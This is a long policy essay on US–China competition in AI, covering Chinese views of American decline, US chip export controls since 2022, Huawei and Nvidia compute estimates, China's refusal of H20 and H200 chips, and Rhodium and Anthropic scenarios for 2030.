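Chinese writers have been making a similar argument about the United States for years. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China, tried to measure how common it was in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* (China Leadership Monitor, 2021). He searched a large database of Chinese journals and newspapers for articles from 2000 to 2021 with the words for "U.S." and "decline" in the same sentence. He also searched for two slogans, "great changes unseen in a century" and "a rising East and a declining West". He then compared sources by how closely they represented the leadership, ranking ministry statements and the main *People's Daily* editorials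 highest, articles under official pen names next, and signed pieces by scholars last.

By 2021 the idea of American decline was common in Chinese writing, especially in journals. The phrase "great changes unseen in a century" appeared far more often after Xi used it in December 2017. Officials were more careful than scholars. In July 2021 Vice Foreign Minister Le Yucheng said the United States was still the most powerful major country and would be "insurmountable for a long time to come". Swaine found no published text in which Xi unambiguously used the slogan about a declining West.

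Five years later, *Occidental Fall*, by Czin and Matthias, repeated the searches. Both slogans had become much less common in academic journals since 2021, though they still appeared more often than before Donald Trump's first election. In newspapers, their use had risen sharply again over the past year. The paper also includes the quotation that Swaine could not find. In a 2023 speech to new members of the party's Central Committee, Xi contrasted "the rise of the East and decline of the West". The party journal *Qiushi* published it in January 2025.

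Such counts may be a poor guide to leaders' beliefs. Xi made his remark, which did not become public until 2025, while the slogan was becoming rarer in journals. A count also treats agreement and disagreement alike. It would include a 2020 article in which the scholar Liu Weidong called the rise of the East a broad trend in order to argue that the West would remain stronger for a long time. Officials also tend to repeat whatever the leader says, so a slogan's frequency may reflect obedience as much as conviction.

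Czin and Matthias found that Chinese commentators treated opposite American policies as signs of the same decline. When Joe Biden strengthened alliances, the commentators wrote of "hegemonic anxiety", and when Donald Trump neglected alliances, they called that a symptom of decline too. Analysts who read every American action this way will be slow to notice if they are wrong.

Many of these Chinese strategists also expect the United States to become more violent as it declines, much as Brands and Beckley argue about China. Beijing mostly took this as a reason for patience. If the United States is declining, China gains little by provoking it while it is still strong enough to hurt China. In 2024, Foreign Ministry officials who were asked about American decline answered that "China will not gamble on the United States losing".

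### "Thank Trump" and the scholars who disagree

On 19 January 2026, the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing marked the first year of Trump's second term with a report titled "Thank Trump", according to Post Alley's *Thanks! Chinese celebrate Trump’s Victories for China in the Past Year* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump heads to China as report points to his 'American decline'* quotes a *New York Times* summary of the report's argument that Trump's tariffs, attacks on allies, immigration policies and assaults on the American political establishment had unintentionally strengthened China.

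The institute's head, Wang Wen, has held several views on American decline. In 2018 he co-wrote an article arguing that America was still on a downward path, and in March 2020 he wrote that its handling of COVID-19 signalled the end of the American century. By 2023 he was telling his readers to accept that America was not declining and would not decline, as Daniel Fu and Arran Hope report in The Diplomat's *There Is No Consensus on American Decline in Beijing*. Wang (2025) then predicted that by 2028 the Chinese would be more confident than ever in saying "Thank you, Trump", and his institute thanked Trump in those words ten months later.

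Wang may have been responding reasonably to events, since the American economy had recovered well by 2023 and Trump's return changed a great deal. But a government planning a ten-year chip programme can make little use of a judgement that reverses every few years.

The political scientist Zheng Yongnian, whose view has been steadier, wrote in 2022 that the West had not fallen but had only risen more slowly than China. *Don’t assume US decline will lead to its fall, warns Chinese scholar* (Chen, 2026) reports him still warning that the dollar and America's lead in emerging technologies will make the United States hard to supplant.

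Chinese scholars can also draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. In 2022, Wang Jisi of Peking University doubted that the American economy was in decline, because the United States had consistently produced 25 to 30 percent of the world's output. *American Power* (Wu 2026) describes weakening growth, citing a fall in that share from over 30 percent in the 1990s to under 25 percent in 2008. *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power*, by Cho and Le Corre, puts the share at around 26 percent now. The American share therefore fell in the 2000s and has stayed roughly level since.

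Wu reports that some Chinese scholars expect the American AI bubble to burst before a mature AI economy develops, as the internet bubble did. That comparison should worry Beijing more than comfort it, because American companies went on to dominate the internet industry even though the crash of 2000 ruined many investors.

Even Chinese writers who are sure of American decline may not expect it soon. He Weiwen, a former Chinese commercial counsellor in San Francisco and New York, told the news site Guancha (*助力中国，让美国人送死？*, 2026) that the decline was real but might take a century, and that America was still far ahead in AI and finance. Such a forecast is of little use in planning for the next decade.

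Fu and Hope concede that most Chinese academics may believe that America is declining. But censors remove opinions that the party has ruled out, so if some scholars can deny American decline in print, the leadership has probably not made it a doctrine that everyone must repeat. Published texts can't show whether Xi believes the slogan himself or uses it to encourage his officials. Czin and Matthias think he does both, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

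American texts have a different limitation, because they mostly express their authors' own views. A Chinese analyst who treated Brands and Beckley's arguments as American policy would be making the same mistake as an American who treated Wang Wen's as Beijing's official position. Leaders do pick up such ideas, though. In August 2023, Biden called China a "ticking time bomb".

### American research and foreign talent

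Outsiders most often fault Washington for cutting research and tightening limits on foreign students and engineers. Burrows (2026), who criticises both policies in *Reverse Sputnik*, reports that the second Trump administration ended or froze more than 7,800 research grants in its first year. It also asked Congress to cut non-defence research by $42 billion, or 21 percent, in 2026, including a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research.

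Congress cut 5 percent instead. The proposed cut of $42 billion was 21 percent of the budget, so the whole budget was about $200 billion and the cut that passed was about $10 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each dollar of such research adds $11.50 to national output over 30 years. On that estimate, one year's cut will reduce output by about $115 billion over that period, less than half of 1 percent of what the American economy produces in a single year. The full proposal would have reduced it by about four times as much. A Chinese planner who counted on the full cut in 2025 would have been badly wrong by 2026, although Burrows warns that the administration may again hold back money that Congress has approved.

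The loss of people may matter more. The administration has revoked about 8,000 student visas, and in August 2025 the government reported that the number of foreign students entering the country had fallen by 19 percent in a year. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related fields left the federal workforce in 2025. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) estimates that two-thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers come from abroad. Its author, an engineering professor, now hears from far fewer foreign students who want to study in America, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

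The administration gives several reasons for these policies. The NSF said in 2025 that it was ending awards, such as those on diversity and misinformation, that didn't fit its priorities. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that bigger research budgets had brought diminishing returns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would revoke the visas of Chinese students who had ties to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields. When Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers in September 2025, he accused employers of using the visas to replace Americans with cheaper labour.

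Some of this is a disagreement about goals rather than a strategic mistake. An administration that sees little value in misinformation research loses nothing, by its own standards, when it stops funding that research. Turning away engineers is harder to defend, because the same administration wants to win the AI race. The policy could still be right if enough of those engineers would have taken secrets home, but the administration has published little evidence of that, and many of them would have spent their careers at American companies.

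The damage from American visa policy comes slowly. A student who stayed away from the United States in 2025 might have become a senior researcher around 2035. China's national plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, so the policy will do little to help China meet that date. A later president could also reverse the policy before most of the harm is done.

### Price wars and rival provinces in China

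The Chinese counterpart is wasteful domestic competition, which Chinese commentators call *neijuan*, or involution. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how it works in AI. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of one of its models by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and the price war drove many smaller firms out of the market. In May 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its latest model by 75 percent. Companies also spend millions luring researchers from one another, and more than thirty provincial governments back their favoured firms. In its plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions, not national need, as the reason for its AI spending.

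Lin attributes China's rise in AI as much to involution, the intense market competition that keeps firms' margins tiny, as to state direction. He thinks Washington is responding to a centrally planned rival that doesn't exist. Firms that survive years of this competition have had to learn to build good models cheaply. Still, Beijing regards involution as a problem and began a campaign against it in several industries in 2025, and an American could reasonably conclude that China is wasting money and talent on a large scale.

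Electric cars and solar panels offer some support for this view. Chinese provinces subsidised too many manufacturers in both industries, prices collapsed and a lot of public money was lost. The surviving firms now lead the world, so anyone who had forecast failure from the bankruptcies would have misjudged the competition China's rivals would face. Their success doesn't make the waste good policy, since China might have reached the same position for less.

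Outsiders have trouble telling strength from strain, even in a single case. DeepSeek's 75 percent price cut is a sign of strength if its model had become cheaper to run, but a sign of strain if the company is selling at a loss to keep its customers. They would need the company's accounts to know which. American laboratories also lose money and poach each other's staff, but American strategists seldom count that as a national error.

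### Self-reliance and the America it prepares for

Despite slogans about American decline, Beijing seems to be preparing for errors and not relying on them, in the terms used earlier. The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to strengthen technological self-reliance. Cho and Le Corre expect Beijing to strengthen its own supply chains so that American sanctions do less harm. Such a programme is expensive, and it is useful mainly if the United States remains strong enough to cut China off. A government that was sure America would soon be weak could save the money.

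Xi's reluctance to let Chinese firms depend on American chips, however, does not show whether he thinks American decline is accelerating. Cho and Le Corre think he would push self-reliance even harder if he decided that it was, partly to show that China could overtake the United States despite its restrictions.

Actions that pay off only if Washington gives way are more revealing. In the autumn of 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in phones, motors and fighter jets. Czin and Matthias see this as a move from defence to offence, and see new confidence in the party's proposals for the five-year plan, which promise to "gain strategic initiative". At the end of October Xi and Trump met in South Korea, where China suspended the controls for a year and the United States removed some tariffs. The gamble worked without requiring an American blunder, because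 it exploited America's dependence on Chinese minerals, a structural weakness that Washington knows about and is trying to fix.

The more doubtful assumption in Beijing's plan is that the Chinese state can support domestic suppliers for years while property prices are weak, local governments are in debt and the workforce is shrinking. Medeiros wonders whether Xi receives reliable information about how serious these problems are. Beijing can more easily hear open debate about America's prospects than about China's. Chinese scholars can publish articles doubting that America is in decline, but in December 2023 the Ministry of State Security warned the public against people who talk down China's economy.

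## Chip export controls since 2022 as a test

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". The policy relied on assumptions about China, America's allies and Washington's own officials, and after four years it is possible to see how some of them turned out.

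### From chipmaking tools to trained models

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that Washington targeted chips mainly as a way to limit China's AI. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute (GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors). Only a few companies can make suitable chips, and they depend on machines from a handful of suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The 2022 rule tried to block three ways a Chinese developer could get such chips.

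1. *Making them in China.* Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. The most precise machines use extreme ultraviolet light and come only from the Dutch company ASML, which has never had permission to ship them to China. The 2022 rule also cut off American tools, parts and engineers from Chinese factories that made advanced chips.
2. *Ordering them from a foreign factory.* TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, depends on American equipment. Washington used this to claim authority over TSMC's products, and barred it from making powerful AI chips for Chinese customers without a licence.
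3. *Buying them from Nvidia.* The rule required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100, exceeded both.

If all three routes closed, Chinese laboratories would have fewer and weaker chips, so they would run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, and their models would fall further behind. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in another country's data centres.

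### Assumptions about China, allies and enforcement

The controls relied on a structural weakness rather than on Chinese errors, because even a very well-run Chinese programme would need many years to develop its own extreme ultraviolet machines. The riskier assumption was that Chinese factories wouldn't get far with older machines. TSMC had used such machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer), so engineers already knew it was possible, though slow and expensive.

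Washington acted first and brought in its allies later. Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chipmaking tools took effect in July and September 2023, and Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime. China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of that year. Washington did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, until December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stored more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips.

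Washington assumed it could enforce its own controls. That required a small bureau to write limits that Nvidia's engineers couldn't design around, and then to track chips through resellers in several countries. Nvidia got around the first limits in about a month by slowing the links between its chips without reducing their processing power. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and later the H800, until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023.

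### A phone and a chatbot

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. Engineers who took it apart found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which showed that the older machines could make chips good enough at least for phones.

AI chips are harder to make than phone chips, partly because they are much larger. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A with no defects is e^(−DA). Suppose D is 0.2, an invented figure. About 82 percent of 1-square-centimetre chips, roughly the size of a phone chip, would then be free of defects. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and only 26 percent of such pieces would be free of defects. For its next generation, Huawei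 planned to rely much more on SMIC and shrank the pieces to about 4 square centimetres, which would raise the share to 45 percent. Epoch AI thinks this was probably why Huawei shrank them.

The 910C is also poor evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory in it. Huawei had obtained the silicon despite the controls, so its best AI chip of 2025 depended a good deal on weak enforcement.

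In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. DeepSeek put the cost of the underlying model's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It had trained that model on 2,048 H800s, American chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first export limits, so R1 showed little about China's ability to make chips.

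It did count against the last step in Washington's reasoning, that scarce compute would lead to weak models. One good training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, and a follower can learn from what the leader has published. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and argued that the American advantage lay in total compute. A country needs that total to serve customers and try many ideas at once. This helps explain how Chinese models can be months behind American ones even though the United States has many times as much compute.

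DeepSeek later tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### An attempt to keep China dependent

After the 2023 limits, Nvidia designed a still weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, worried that the Chinese military would use it, and reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, a Bloomberg report from the same day, quotes him as saying that America sold China only its fourth-best chip, and wanted to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. In Quartz's fuller version, Lutnick added that China was "more than capable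 of building their own", so the United States had to stay one step ahead to keep its Chinese customers.

The plan to sell H20s to China was an attempt to induce an error. Buying the chips would make sense for each Chinese company, but together the purchases would keep China dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off, which Beijing's policy was meant to prevent. Such a plan works best if the rival doesn't think about it, but Lutnick had described it on television.

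On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. It was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied putting in any back door. The suspicion had some basis, since an American senator had introduced a bill in May to require location checks on exported chips. The historian Chris Miller remarks in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* that the July reversal had looked like a straightforward win for China, but Beijing hesitated.

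The best evidence that Lutnick's words mattered is a *Financial Times* report from that August. According to Engadget's summary, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, officials found the remarks "insulting", and the internet regulator told large companies to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a security review. The planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* explains that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the drug trade on China.

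But Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025) quotes the *Financial Times*' source as saying only that the speech gave the regulators "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips. They had been doing so for years and had already told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from domestic makers. ByteDance and Alibaba had long resisted, saying they needed Nvidia. They began to reconsider after testing chips from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, during the American ban in April. That ban probably did more to change their minds than anything Lutnick said.

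China's later restrictions extended beyond the H20. In September the regulator told companies to cancel orders for an Nvidia workstation chip that several of them had planned to buy in the tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which GDN Online describes as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Four days later the White House adviser David Sacks said the Chinese were rejecting the H200 too. In a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation", and that Beijing had "figured that out". Beijing was then considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry.

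In January 2026 Washington began reviewing H200 exports case by case. That month, superiors told Chinese customs agents that H200s were not permitted, while Beijing discussed exemptions for universities and research, according to The Standard. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group offered another explanation at the time, that Beijing was holding out for bigger concessions before Trump's visit in April. The first deliveries came only in August, under individual import licences. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason.

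Lutnick's remark therefore probably hardened a policy that already existed, and may have brought the August guidance forward. The *Financial Times* account relies on anonymous officials, and in public Beijing gave security as its reason. The plan would probably have failed even if he had said nothing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had been arguing in public for months that America should keep Chinese developers on its technology, so Beijing could have worked out the plan without Lutnick. His phrase mainly helped the agencies that wanted stricter limits, much as SDI had helped the Soviet defence industry. It also made the position of the commerce and foreign ministries, which had been more welcoming to Nvidia, much harder to defend.

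### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one abroad. In May 2026 *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that there were no caps on such rentals, even for chips far better than the H200, and that nobody had published a figure for how much compute was rented this way. A planner in Washington could therefore know roughly how many chips China made and imported without knowing how much compute its laboratories used.

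Leaks in November showed that enforcement had been going badly. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau. The department also reportedly delayed blacklisting the firm for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted action. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the story broke.

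A week earlier the bureau had issued its rule on rented compute. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which suggests little confidence in the bureau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as one system count together, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American companies.

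The threshold is low enough to affect modern training runs, which can use tens of thousands of chips. But the rule depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and the same bureau has to enforce it. It took effect on 19 November, too recently to judge its results.

### Chinese compute in late 2026

Analysts compare different chips by expressing their processing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this measure to one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. The four buildings with heavy cooling came to 286 megawatts. They then inferred from Huawei's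 sales over time which chips were probably inside.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings in operation at Horinger hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined compute of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest AI site. Because nobody outside can see the chips, their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

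Annual output supports the same conclusion as the pair of sites, which could be misleading about the two countries on its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. The longer Epoch AI report they summarise gives the underlying figures.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
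| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is six to seven times as powerful on paper, so its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times as large. The gap is probably larger in practice because Nvidia's software is more mature.

About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory from its stockpile or smugglers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Only about 240,000 combine Huawei's design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

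DeepSeek is nevertheless committing to Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest design. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each chip has about half the processing power of an H100, so the site would be about as powerful as Horinger is now.

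China's total compute is less certain than Huawei's output. Rhodium Group projects a sevenfold gap for 2027, much smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, partly because Chinese firms also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using that compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across data centres of every kind, compared with 56 in the United States.

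### A lead bought or a rival hastened

Supporters of the controls can point out that China has more than two fifths as much data-centre capacity as America, measured in power, but a much smaller fraction of its compute. The main shortage is evidently of advanced chips rather than buildings or electricity, and the controls cover the tools, foundries and memory needed to make those chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge being short of compute. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States this year, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure but supports the same conclusion.

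The argument that the controls hastened Chinese self-reliance rests on the trend in Chinese chips. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make nearly twice as many in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check that claim against what is known about the hardware. If the claim is true, Chinese chips have improved greatly since the R2 failure.

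Software may matter more than any of these numbers. Nvidia's software improved because leading laboratories kept finding and reporting its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could now do the same for Huawei's software, since the controls push more of their work onto Huawei chips, but it says this has barely begun. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Some of the most emphatic claims that the controls have spurred Chinese self-reliance come from companies with an interest in making them. Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China, said in December 2025 that three years of controls had "fueled America's foreign competitors". Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's own output make that claim hard to accept.

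Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. China had made chips a national priority by 2015, and Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so Beijing had strong reasons to build a domestic industry before October 2022. Huawei's observed output of 1.5 million AI chips this year is consistent with several different effects. The controls and their aftermath raised output by half if Huawei would otherwise have made a million chips, and had no effect if it would have made 1.5 million anyway. Without controls it might also have made more, because SMIC could have bought better machines and Huawei could have kept using TSMC.

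The reversals of 2025 come closest to an experiment. Washington offered China the H20 and then the H200, but Beijing kept promoting domestic chips. This counts against the idea that relaxing the controls now would restore Chinese dependence. It is much weaker evidence on whether imposing them in 2022 was a mistake, because by 2025 Beijing had seen that Washington could cut off supplies at will, and a later offer could not undo that.

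Both readings could also be right for different years. The controls may have left China with much less compute in 2026 than it would otherwise have had, and may still give it a stronger chip industry in 2035. An overall verdict depends on how much each of those years matters, which in turn depends on how quickly AI becomes decisive, if it ever does.

### Whether refusing American chips is a mistake

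Refusing Nvidia's chips serves Beijing's goal of self-reliance but, at least for a while, hinders its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The immediate harm looks large. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year, or more than seven Horingers. That count may be too high, because even at $20,000 each the chips would be worth $12 billion, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold. But even a third of that number would be a lot of compute for companies that say they are short of it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that China's own chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029, and opposed the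 sales for that reason.

Beijing had found a way to limit the harm from refusing American chips at home. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could train models on American chips abroad while data centres at home bought from Huawei. This was clever, but it depended on Washington continuing to let Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing was therefore relying on an American error, or at least on a gap in American controls. If Washington enforces the November rule, refusing chips at home will do China much more harm.

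In return for refusing Nvidia's chips, China gets some protection against being cut off. Washington blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within about three months, so a company that builds its products around Nvidia's chips is taking a real risk. Refusing the chips also makes Chinese engineers work on Huawei's software, which they would probably neglect if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

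Refusing H200s does little to increase the number of Chinese-made chips this year, because Huawei is short of memory and refusal doesn't produce any. It might raise later domestic output through better software and surer demand, but nobody has measured this effect. If China loses 600,000 H100s' worth of compute now and refusal raises later output by 10 percent, the gain at Huawei's present output is 88,000 H100s' worth a year. China would then need nearly seven years to recover the lost compute, by which time the chips it refused would be obsolete. If refusal raised output by 50 percent, China would need less than a year and a half.

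Over the next two or three years, near-total refusal looks like a mistake by China's own goals, and a serious one if AI is about to automate AI research. Over ten or fifteen years, it could easily prove sound. Beijing could also have taken a middle course, requiring companies to buy every good chip Huawei could make and letting them import the rest. That would have kept most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks. The August import licences resembled this policy, but Beijing approved too few chips to make much difference.

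American officials who see China's refusal as a blunder should be careful about relying on it. Some might favour selling H200s on the theory that the sales do no harm because Beijing won't let the chips in. But much of the guidance against Nvidia in 2025 was informal, and one of the *Financial Times*' sources said this left room to change it later. If Beijing changes its mind, the chips in Hong Kong are already close to the mainland.

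## Scenarios of the AI race under different assumptions

Rhodium Group published projections of the American compute lead in 2030 about two weeks after Washington's rule on rented compute took effect. It calculated the lead for each combination of two American policies and two possible outcomes for China's chip factories. Nobody can forecast the lead precisely, but comparing the four results shows which assumption affects it most.

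### Four ratios for 2030

Under the looser policy, Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington withdraws the H200 licences, cracks down on smuggling and enforces its limits on rented compute. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than China.

| American lead in 2030 | China's chip production disappoints | China's chip production succeeds |
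|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Added by strictness | 12 | 2 |

If the two Chinese outcomes are equally likely, strictness adds 7 to the ratio on average, and 6 of those 7 come from the case where Chinese production disappoints. Most of the projected gain therefore depends on Chinese failure, which a shortage of good machines and memory could cause even if Beijing made no strategic mistake.

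The ratio makes this dependence look greater than it is for some purposes. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in all four cases. If China's factories underperform, it has 20 units under looser controls and 6 under strict ones. If they succeed, it has 33 and 20. Strict controls reduce China's compute by about 14 units in the first case and about 13 in the second, which is practically the same given Rhodium's rounding. The ratio jumps to 17 when controls are strict and factories underperform because China's total is so small. A planner who worries about how many AI hackers China could run should count units, and will find strict enforcement about equally useful either way. One who hopes to out-research China should look at the ratio, and needs Chinese factories to underperform.

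Strict enforcement also has the better worst case. Its lowest ratio, 5, equals the highest possible under looser controls. If only compute mattered, strict enforcement would be the better choice whatever happened in Chinese factories, and it would not rely on a Chinese error.

Once strictness has drawbacks, the case for it can depend on Chinese failure. If the drawbacks are as bad as losing 1 point of the ratio, strictness is worthwhile whether or not Chinese production disappoints. If they are as bad as losing 5 points, it is worthwhile only if Chinese production disappoints, so choosing it in advance makes sense only if the chance of that exceeds 30 percent. At 9 points, the chance has to exceed 70 percent.

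### What the ratios leave out

Lost sales are the most obvious cost of export controls, because American companies could have invested some of the revenue in better chips. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, think the present controls fail both because key technology leaks to China and because American firms have less reason to invest. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that hawks underrate the damage if tight controls lead foreigners to create better technology, and that doves overlook how much of a large export trade would end up in China and Russia anyway.

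China could also retaliate by withholding minerals. Rhodium expects fear of this to help keep Washington on a muddled path between the two policies. The projections stop in 2030, but a Chinese chip industry that had succeeded by then would presumably keep growing.

The ratio compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, so it does not directly compare American AI companies with Chinese ones. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models to spread. A data centre in Virginia that ran a Chinese model all day would still count towards the American side.

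The starting point is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates China's current compute at between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100s, a fivefold range that is wider than the difference either policy makes in Rhodium's projections. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, over five times the capacity of the Huawei site at Horinger. If that is right, strict enforcement could achieve a lot, but the people responsible for it have been missing shipments on a very large scale.

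Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. This makes it more plausible that Chinese production will disappoint, but it doesn't rule out success, since the United States would keep a threefold or fivefold lead even then.

### Anthropic's two futures

In May 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published *2028*, which describes two versions of the year 2028. The company expects AI to have transformed science and industry by then. In the good version, Washington has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the bad version, Washington has done nothing or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese factories and armed forces have adopted them faster, and much of the developing world runs on cheap Chinese data centres.

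Anthropic assumes a weak Chinese chip industry in both scenarios and varies American policy. It leaves out the case in which Chinese production succeeds, which is where strict policy helps least in Rhodium's table. Its reasons are mainly that China lacks the best chipmaking machines and has trouble making memory, and Epoch AI's figures support them. But the scenarios don't show whether the plan would still work if Chinese production succeeded.

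Anthropic treats China as a capable rival. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and keep up by getting American chips through loopholes and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Much as Pericles warned the Athenians about their own mistakes, the company worries more about American carelessness, and describes the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

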